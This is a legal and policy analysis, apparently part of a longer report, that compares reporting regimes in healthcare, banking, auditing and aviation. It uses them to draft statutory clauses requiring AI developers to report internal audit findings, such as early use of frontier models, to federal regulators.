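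To receive protected reports under the U.S. Code, an organization must certify to the federal health department that improving patient safety is its main activity and that it has qualified staff. It must also have contracts with more than one healthcare provider in every two-year period, disclose its financial ties to those providers, and not be a health insurer. Similar conditions would address part of Charlie Bullock's worry about protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, because the law could limit protection to disclosures made to groups that meet them.

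What a hospital prepares for such an organization and sends to it becomes "patient safety work product". That status brings several protections:

- Courts can't order anyone to hand it over in a civil case, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence.
- Public-records laws don't reach it.
- The protection usually survives when the hospital or the organization shares the material in a way the act permits, including with the Food and Drug Administration about a product it regulates.
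- A hospital can't punish an employee who reports in good faith, either internally for the organization's use or directly to the organization. An employee whom it does punish can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

The protection for employees would matter a great deal in AI. Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. If a similar law had covered reports to METR, and he had made one in good faith about a safety problem, OpenAI couldn't lawfully have dismissed him for it.

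The act doesn't protect a patient's medical record, any other original record, or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from its reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a safety organization. The example company's access logs would be original records, and its auditors wrote their report for the board, so neither would be protected. The company could write a new analysis for METR and protect that, but the shareholder would still get the audit report.

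Hospitals and plaintiffs have fought mostly over records that state law requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital asked for an incident report. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act didn't protect the report, because state rules required the hospital to produce such reports. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court softened this position and let a hospital keep the information in its protected system as long as it also met its duties to the state. If it didn't, a judge could search the system for the information the state should have received.

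Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), holding that the federal act didn't override patients' right to records of medical errors, which voters had added to the state constitution. The US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals in *Tibbs* and *Charles*. In 2016 the federal health department had broadly supported the plaintiffs' reading of the act, saying that a record made to satisfy an outside obligation isn't protected.

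An AI version would face the same problem. SB 53 already requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments, so a company might claim that the high biological score belonged to its protected file, while a plaintiff would argue that it was part of a mandatory report. The legislature would have to specify which category such results fall into.

The protection can also shut out regulators. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from the state agency that licenses pharmacists. The federal act bars administrative subpoenas as well as private ones, and its exception for criminal cases applies only after a judge has reviewed the material. If Congress copied the act for AI without changes, METR might learn more about a broken framework than it otherwise would, but the California attorney general might have less access to that information.

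Hospitals seem to find the system useful. A 2019 report by the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97% found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later errors. These figures reflect the hospitals' opinions rather than measured falls in deaths or injuries. About four in ten hospitals still weren't taking part after more than a decade, and some said they were unsure what the law protected.

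### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must also report on their customers. The U.S. Code (2020) lets the Treasury require them to report any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law. A bank generally has 30 days after it detects the facts to report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which makes the report available to law enforcement. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and officials may do so only where their duties require it.

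The immunity is unusually broad. A bank that reports, and any employee who makes the report, "shall not be liable to any person" for it under federal or state law or under any contract. FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections for Financial Institutions* traces this safe harbor to 1992. The report itself is also protected from disclosure, and FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* tells money services businesses, such as check cashers, to refuse a subpoena for one and notify FinCEN.

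Courts have mostly enforced banks' immunity for reporting suspicious activity, even when a report harmed an innocent person. In *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (FindLaw), a businessman sued a bank for malicious prosecution, unlawful arrest and defamation. The trial court ruled for the bank, and in 2003 the First Circuit agreed, without requiring the bank to prove its good faith. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier expected banks to have a good-faith suspicion. According to National Law Review's *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision?* (2018), courts still disagree about how far the protection goes.

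A similar clause would be better for the head of audit than anything in current California law, because it covers contracts. The company couldn't sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement if she reported to the named agency. But the clause only gives immunity from liability, so the company might still be able to dismiss her unless another law stopped it.

The system's best-known fault is over-reporting. A bank can face a large penalty for failing to report but faces little consequence for filing an unnecessary report. In a 2011 paper, the economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf, because investigators can't easily tell which reports matter if banks report everything that might later look bad. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study of 19 banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about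 only 4% of its reports.

The institute lobbies for banks, which want to file fewer reports, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports filed under the banking secrecy laws. Many of the reports are clearly useful, but FinCEN evidently accepts that the paperwork had become excessive. In October 2025, it told banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file.

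Over-reporting would probably be less severe in AI than in banking, because a handful of developers might each have a few dozen serious findings a year, while banks handle millions of transactions. The greater danger is that an agency with few biologists would receive a hundred reports about late paperwork and miss the one about a model that exceeds the risk threshold.

A more basic difference is that a bank mostly reports other people's conduct, while an AI developer would be reporting its own. The ban on tipping off the customer makes sense when he might move his money, but it would serve no purpose if the company already knew everything in the report. The immunity would also be less valuable to a developer, because it covers the act of reporting and not the violation being reported. The statute expressly leaves governments free to sue, so the California attorney general could still seek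 a penalty for the three early starts.

Banks must report suspicious customers to FinCEN, but this duty does little about a bank's own failures, as the TD Bank case shows. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. The Justice Department said that the bank's internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. The law did not require the bank to send the auditors' findings to FinCEN.

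### Auditors who may tell a British regulator

Under section 342 of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an auditor of a regulated financial firm "does not contravene any duty" merely by giving information or an opinion to the regulator, whether or not the regulator asked for it. The auditor must act in good faith and reasonably believe that the information is relevant to the regulator's work.

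"Any duty" in section 342 covers confidentiality agreements, employment contracts and professional rules. If California had such a clause for AI auditors, the head of audit wouldn't have to ask whether her letter contained a trade secret, or whether she was reporting a violation of law or only a danger. But section 342 covers only auditors whom a statute requires a firm to appoint, which in practice means outside accountants. An internal auditor at a London bank has to rely on whistleblower law instead.

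*The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* require a firm's auditor to report to the regulator if, for example, the auditor reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a rule and that the possible breach may be of material significance to the regulator in deciding whether to act. A 2023 statute provides for the regulations' repeal, but the repeal had not taken effect by February 2024. When an auditor of a bank or investment firm makes a required report, the firm's management normally learns of it at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons to withhold it from them.

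*SUP 3.8 Rights and duties of auditors*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, says that auditors need lawful authority to pass on confidential information they receive from the regulator.

Britain began requiring bank auditors to report concerns to regulators after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 amid a huge fraud. An official inquiry had found that giving auditors the right to report wasn't enough. Even with the duty in place, auditors and regulators met far too rarely before the 2008 financial crisis, according to a 2011 report by a House of Lords committee, which blamed both.

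In August 2024, the FCA fined PwC £15 million, the first time it had fined an audit firm for breaking the duty. PwC had audited London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public. While auditing the 2016 accounts, PwC's staff came to suspect fraud, partly because the company gave them misleading information and a senior figure there treated them aggressively. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were sound and signed them, but it never told the FCA about its suspicions. The company failed in 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 investors.

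The London Capital case suggests how an AI auditor might also fail to report. She might suspect that staff were using models early, then accept management's explanation and conclude that there was nothing to report. Requiring auditors to report as soon as they have a reasonable suspicion gets information to the regulator earlier, but it also produces more false alarms.

### A one-day deadline for the board

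American accountants have a duty that starts later and gives the board a last chance to act. It comes from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. An outside accounting firm that learns of a possible illegal act while auditing a company's accounts works out whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
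2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the firm tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
3. The firm reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management and the board haven't dealt with it properly, and the firm would therefore have to qualify its audit opinion or resign.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the accountants a copy of its notice.
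5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the accountants have one more business day to send their own report to the SEC, even if they resign.

Private plaintiffs can't sue the accounting firm over what it writes in the report to the SEC. The SEC can fine the firm for willfully failing to report. The SEC said in 2008 that it keeps the notices and reports confidential as investigative records.

The order of these steps is the most useful part. The company can report its own problem first, so the accountants never have to bypass an honest board. They also don't have to decide whether the public interest justifies breaking a confidence, because the deadline determines whether they report. A board gains nothing by staying silent, since the SEC will hear about the problem a day later.

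Companies almost never reach the last steps. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) counted six reports in the law's first four years. According to SEC's *Submission for OMB Review* (2025), the agency still receives fewer than ten a year and estimates that all companies together spend five hours a year on the paperwork.

The threat of a report may lead boards to fix problems before the deadline starts, which could partly explain the low early count, but such fixes would leave no reports to prove it. The count can't simply mean that there was little to report, because Enron admitted shortly before it collapsed in December 2001 that it had overstated its profits since 1997. The conditions for reporting are also demanding. An accounting firm has to conclude that its client, which pays its fees, broke the law, that the effect is material and that the board has failed to act. In 2005, KPMG paid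 about $22 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Xerox, including a finding that it had not met its duties under Section 10A.

The example finding would stop at step 2. Using the models early broke SB 53, so it was an illegal act, but a $3 million penalty is trivial in the accounts of a company with $20 billion in revenue. The board also ordered a repair. Even if it had refused, the law would still judge seriousness by the effect on the accounts, not by whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A similar law for AI would need a different test.

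### Aircraft makers' staff who act for the regulator

The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. Boeing, for example, pays employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design or a finished plane meets the rules. An AI equivalent would be an internal auditor who also had a public duty to CAISI, so that contacting it was part of her job.

The 737 MAX showed the weakness of having a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay that Boeing recorded as potentially catastrophic. The software later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, several of the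 employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the report, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people who do this work, whom Boeing previously chose. The company can't stop them from speaking directly to the agency, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined personally. The act also extended aviation's whistleblower law, which had covered airlines and their contractors, to employees of aircraft makers.

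These protections have only partly worked. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization had left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through decisions about pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed one of these representatives to help the company meet its delivery schedule by approving a 737 MAX that the representative had already decided didn't comply.

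It would be harder to give an AI auditor this kind of power. An airline can't fly a new type of plane until the FAA certifies it, so a representative who refuses to sign can delay the company. No American law requires a developer to have a model certified before its staff start using it. The rules on interference are easier to copy, because they only require the company to have someone whose job is to tell an outside body the truth. Korbak says he had such a job at OpenAI without comparable protection.

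### Inspectors general

Federal inspectors general are internal auditors who can see all of their agency's records and must by law report to Congress twice a year. The agency head forwards these reports and can add comments but can't change the findings. If an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send that report to Congress within seven days. A company under the same rules would need protections that agencies can do without, because sending every serious finding to Congress would give plaintiffs evidence against it. An agency has no shareholders to sue it when bad news appears and no competitors looking for its secrets, and the government's immunity blocks many lawsuits by people it has harmed. The model also depends on the person in charge respecting it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without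 giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that this was unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

### The models against the obstacles

The table shows what each law does by itself. Other laws sometimes fill the gaps, such as the FOIA exemption for bank examination reports.

| Model | Loss of privilege | Public-records requests | Use of the report in private lawsuits | Company free to stay silent | Risk to the person who reports |
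|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank supervision, section 1828(x)** | Removed for named supervisors | Not addressed | Only privileged papers protected | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| **Aviation programs and Part 193** | Not addressed | Removed | Courts disagree | Remains, but leniency rewards reporting | Reduced, mainly for the reporter's own mistakes |
| **Patient Safety Act** | New privilege for work product | Removed for work product | Removed for work product; original and separate records exposed | Remains | Retaliation banned |
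| **Suspicious activity reports** | Not addressed | Removed | Removed for the report; underlying records exposed | Removed, mostly for customers' conduct | Immunity from lawsuits, not dismissal |
| **UK auditors, section 342** | Not addressed | Limited by confidentiality rules | Not addressed | Removed in set circumstances | No breach of duty; outside auditors only |
| **Section 10A** | Not addressed | Reduced; SEC keeps reports confidential | Accounting firm protected; company exposed | Removed, but only if material to the accounts | Firm can't be sued, but can lose the client |
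| **Aircraft makers' staff after 2020** | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Reduced; staff can go directly to the FAA | Interference and retaliation banned |

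## Drafting a reporting rule for AI developers

A legislator who wants findings like the example to reach the government has four basic options: protect companies that report voluntarily, require companies to report, put examiners inside companies, or rely on whistleblowers.

### Four designs

Under **protected voluntary reporting**, the company decides whether to report, and the law limits what others can do with the report, as in aviation. Because it isn't answering a legal demand, the company can explain freely what went wrong, and even an institute with no powers can receive the explanation. The weakness is that the company chooses what to disclose. A board will more readily report the two models with unremarkable scores than the one above the risk threshold. The agency could receive many frank accounts of small lapses and conclude that the controls work better than they do.

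**Mandatory reporting with immunity.** The law lists the findings a company must report and shields it from some of the consequences. This takes the choice away from the board and gives the agency comparable information from every developer. A legislature should grant immunity only for sending the report, because a developer that also had immunity for the conduct it reported could use a dangerous model early, report it, pay nothing and do the same with the next model. The legislature might also set a lower fine for an accidental violation that the company reports and fixes. Audits may still become less candid, because managers will press the auditors to word serious findings so that they fall below the reporting threshold.

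**A resident examiner** is an outsider who works at the company and reads the audit unit's papers there, so nobody inside has to decide to report. The main danger is capture. After a year among the company's staff, the examiner may see its problems as they do, or want a job there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that inspects American accounting firms. Making the examiner a government employee wouldn't be enough to prevent capture, since the supervisor who was too close to Southwest Airlines worked for the FAA.

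A rule could rely on whistleblowers alone, which is roughly what California does now for the example finding. This costs little, and it can work when the board and management have agreed to conceal a finding, which is when voluntary reporting fails. But only a few people know about such a finding, and each would be risking their career by reporting it. An attorney general who receives no reports therefore can't tell whether a company is safe or its staff are afraid to report.

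A law can combine these. The draft clauses below would require reports of the most serious findings and give voluntary reports of less serious ones the same protection.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The leading federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two committees on July 23. It grew out of a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it.

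The bill provides for two outside checks:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, much as in Illinois.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier judges whether the framework and controls are good enough, including for internal use.

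The verifier comes closest to a resident examiner. It reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company can't soften the text first. But the company chooses its verifier, which creates an obvious risk of capture. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little discipline, because the bill makes verifiers immune from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm.

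The example developer would probably need both checks, and either could reveal the three early starts to the government. But the bill doesn't require a developer to report what its own internal auditors find, so the government would have to wait for outsiders to rediscover it.

The verifier could ask to see the internal audit report, since the bill gives it access to all records reasonably necessary for its work. If lawyers had directed the audit, the company could claim privilege, and the bill has no clause letting the company share privileged papers without waiving privilege. As written, the bill would therefore give developers a new reason to put lawyers in charge of their safety audits.

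Brundage and colleagues also focus on outside auditors. They would give these auditors access to governance records and staff interviews, and have full reports sent to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. They propose safe harbors for good-faith auditing that follows established practices. Their eight recommendations don't mention privilege or findings by a company's own auditors.

### The clauses in order

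This text is for a federal law. It assumes that Congress also creates the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and requires large developers to have an internal audit unit.

**1. Trigger**

> A developer shall report any internal audit finding that it used or released a frontier model before completing a safeguard that its published framework requires, if the model exceeds a risk threshold in the framework or the developer has not finished testing it. The report shall describe every other known failure of the same safeguard.

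The first sentence excludes most late paperwork from the reporting requirement. The example finding qualifies because of the high-scoring model, and the second sentence covers the other two. The law should define a finding by its content, or companies will avoid reporting findings by calling them "observations". A developer could also avoid reporting by promising less in its framework. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

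**2. Recipient**

> The developer shall send the report to the Under Secretary and to CAISI. They may share it with other agencies and certified private evaluators that accept the same restrictions.

The report then reaches both an enforcer and people who understand biological evaluations, but developers may become more guarded with CAISI as a result. The June draft would have further changed CAISI's relationship with developers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers and received their reports.

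**3. Deadline**

> The developer shall report within 15 days after the head of audit records the finding, whether or not the board has voted. If the developer misses that deadline, the head of audit shall send the report on the next business day.

An annual report would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company could release three more models before the next yearly audit. A 72-hour limit suits a cyberattack but is too short for audit findings, because auditors need time to check dates and hear management's explanation.

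The second sentence follows the accountants' rule in Section 10A. It also gives the head of audit a legal responsibility to disclose, which her professional standards call for.

**4. No waiver of privilege**

> Giving information to a recipient under this act does not waive any privilege or protection against anyone else, in federal or state court. No recipient may demand privileged material. A developer shall report the facts in clause 1 even if a lawyer directed the audit.

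This would reverse *Pacific Pictures* for these reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does something similar for companies that share signs of cyberattacks with the government. The June draft would have extended that act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The last sentence stops companies from using the clause to keep the dates secret by routing them through a general counsel.

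**5. Confidentiality and public records**

> Recipients shall use the report only to reduce AI risks and to enforce this act. They shall withhold it from the public under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, and no state public-records law applies to it. Within 12 months, the Under Secretary shall publish a summary of the failure and state whether the developer has fixed it.

Confidentiality statutes enacted since 2009 qualify for FOIA's exemption for such laws only if they cite the paragraph that creates the exemption. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from FOIA without citing that paragraph, which leaves the protection open to dispute. The Act's exemption also doesn't cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries on internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive many of these documents, but the bill doesn't exempt their copies from state records laws. An unrelated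 June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has safer wording because it requires officials to withhold information "without discretion" and cites the right paragraph.

The published summary keeps a confidential system from hiding a failure indefinitely, as one did with Silicon Valley Bank. It can still omit sensitive details. For instance, in their guide to internal-use reports, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend sending signs of insider threats to regulators in confidence and generally leaving them out of public summaries.

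**6. Use in lawsuits**

> No one may obtain the report for a private lawsuit or use it as evidence in one. The same applies to any document that the developer created solely to prepare the report. This clause does not protect facts or any other records, including the internal audit report and access logs.

Congress used this approach in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The example shareholder could still get the audit report, but not the company's letter to the Under Secretary explaining why the access system failed.

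Congress can impose such a rule on state courts too. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a widower wanted records about the intersection where his wife died in a crash. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that keeps road-safety data out of state and federal lawsuits if an agency compiled it to seek federal highway money. Records made for other purposes stayed available.

Clause 6 may be the hardest to pass. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October draft by a House Democrat that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. A supporter of that draft could still accept clause 6, because plaintiffs would lose only documents that wouldn't otherwise exist.

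**7. Protection of the auditor**

> A person who gives information to a recipient in good faith breaches no duty or contract. A developer may not punish an employee, contractor or director for doing so, or for answering a certified evaluator's questions within the agreed scope. Anyone it punishes may sue for reinstatement, lost pay and damages.

The wording on evaluators covers employees who, like Tomek Korbak, deal with an evaluator as part of their job. The June draft included whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the July bill has none. Capitol Releases describes the July text as the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". That may explain the omission, because other committees usually handle employment law.

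**8. Review of redactions**

> The developer shall send recipients the full report. The head of audit shall approve every redaction in any version that the developer publishes. If the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad, the developer shall restore the text within seven days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal and participating state officials can challenge a redaction in a verifier's report. The Under Secretary has 30 days to rule, but the bill sets no deadline for restoring the text. The bill is also unclear about whether the Under Secretary receives the yearly compliance audit unredacted. One provision gives her a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send her an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

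**9. Penalty for obstruction**

> A developer that reports late or leaves out a material fact shall pay up to $1 million for each day until it corrects the failure. An executive who alters a finding or pressures an auditor to do so is personally liable. A developer that reports on time and fixes an accidental violation shall pay no more than half the usual fine for that violation.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty has to grow. Suppose the three early starts carry a fine of $3 million, and the company thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught if it stays silent. Reporting costs $3 million. Silence costs 10% of the fine plus the penalty for concealment, so reporting is cheaper only if

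0.10 × ($3 million + penalty) > $3 million,

which requires a penalty above $27 million. At $1 million a day, that takes 28 days. If reporting halves the fine, the penalty only has to exceed $12 million. A flat penalty of $1 million would work only if the company put its chance of getting caught above 75%.

Raising the fine for the underlying violation can discourage reporting. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately, so three early starts of 20 days each could cost $60 million. Without a discount for reporting, the concealment penalty would have to exceed $540 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which make silence more tempting.

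### Limits on state privilege law

California could pass most of these clauses itself, but its no-waiver clause would not protect the example company in the shareholder's suit, where the company needs it most. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, federal courts apply state privilege law only to claims and defenses that state law governs. The shareholder's claim under Rule 10b-5 is federal, so *Pacific Pictures* would still apply. A state version of clause 6 would have much the same problem.

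Adding a state claim wouldn't change this. In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), the parents of a man who died after jail staff restrained him wanted the jail's medical review of his death. Arizona law made such reviews confidential, but the parents had brought both federal and state claims, so the Ninth Circuit applied federal privilege law and ordered disclosure.

A California clause would bind the state's courts on state-law claims, and the legislature controls the state's attorney general and public-records law. The clause might eventually influence federal judges too. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege partly because all 50 states had one, but there is no such consensus on AI audits.

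### Constitutional challenges

A company can't refuse to report by claiming the right against self-incrimination, because corporations don't have it. It could argue that a mandatory report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 make that argument plausible. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report to the state on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled similarly on a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested questions about speech.

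Clause 1 requires developers to report facts about a safety procedure, such as when staff opened a model and when its evaluation ended. Courts are much more tolerant of required disclosures of fact than of judgment, so they would probably uphold the clause. A duty to state whether a model is "acceptably safe" would be riskier. The legislature should also keep the report confidential at first, which weakens any claim that the state is forcing the company to criticize itself in public. Confidentiality also reduces the risk that the state would owe compensation under *Monsanto* for publishing trade secrets.

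A resident examiner raises a different constitutional problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. A business must normally have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining, but not for AI. A law giving a government examiner access to audit papers should therefore let the company quickly take an objection to a judge.

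### Whether federal law overrides state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state rules on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's main attempts to do so without one:

- A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
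- A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these repeals SB 53. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. The courts haven't settled the question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court ruled.

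Congress does have that power. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names existing California, New York and Illinois acts as targets.

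The July text would probably block a California version of clause 1. A purely voluntary program should survive because it imposes no obligation, and California's general whistleblower law should survive because it doesn't single out AI developers. These two designs are therefore the safest for a state to adopt, although they provide the weakest guarantee of producing a report.

Trahan has since changed her position. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of an updated summary on November 19, with the full text still to come. Broadband Breakfast reports that the summary calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. A state rule that added internal audit findings to the federal reports might survive, though someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. The July bill expires with the current Congress in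 early January, and Democrats will control the next House.

### What a contract can do without a statute

A developer can write several of the clauses into its agreement with an evaluator such as METR without waiting for Congress. The agreement can specify which findings the evaluator sees, how soon it sees them, who reviews redactions, and what the evaluator may publish if the company withholds something. Brundage and colleagues note that developers now grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Publishing those terms would at least show whether the evaluator's scope includes internal audit findings.

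A contract can also protect employees who talk to the evaluator:

> The developer will not punish any employee for answering the evaluator's questions truthfully and within the agreed scope. Employees may enforce this promise.

California law lets people enforce a contract that the parties made expressly for their benefit, so the second sentence is worth including.

But a contract binds only the parties and those who agree to its terms. The shareholder in the example never promised METR anything and can subpoena METR's copy of the audit report. At most, the contract can require METR to warn the company promptly, so that the company can ask the judge for limits. A contract also can't restore a waived privilege, create an exemption from FOIA or stop the attorney general from seeking a fine, so a company that needs those protections needs a statute.

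### The example finding under each design

Suppose the head of audit records the finding and sends it to the board committee on May 1. The first two rows assume that clauses 4 to 9 apply. The third uses the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers, and the fourth uses current California law.

| Design | Who learns what | When | Who can use it in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protected voluntary reporting** | The Under Secretary and CAISI learn of all three early starts and the high score, if the board agrees | By about May 31, after the board votes, or never | The government can use the report, but the fine is at most half if the lapse was accidental and the company fixes it. Private plaintiffs can get the audit report and logs, but not the company's report to the government |
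| **Mandatory reporting with immunity** | The Under Secretary and CAISI learn the same facts, whatever the board wants | By May 16, or the next business day if the head of audit has to send it | Same as above |
| **Resident examiner** | The examiner can read the audit report and logs. The government gets the examiner's assessment and can ask for the supporting papers | The examiner may know before May 1. The government hears within seven days if the examiner decides that an earlier assurance was wrong, otherwise within about six months | The government can use all of it. Private plaintiffs can seek the audit report and the examiner's assessment, because the bill blocks only FOIA requests |
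| **Whistleblowers alone** | The attorney general learns whatever one employee knows and is willing to send | At any time, or never | The attorney general can use it. Private plaintiffs can seek the audit report, and perhaps the employee's letter |

The designs also differ in whether a shareholder learns she has something to sue over. If the company tells only CAISI and nobody leaks the information, she may never know. Under clause 5, she would find out within a year from the Under Secretary's summary.
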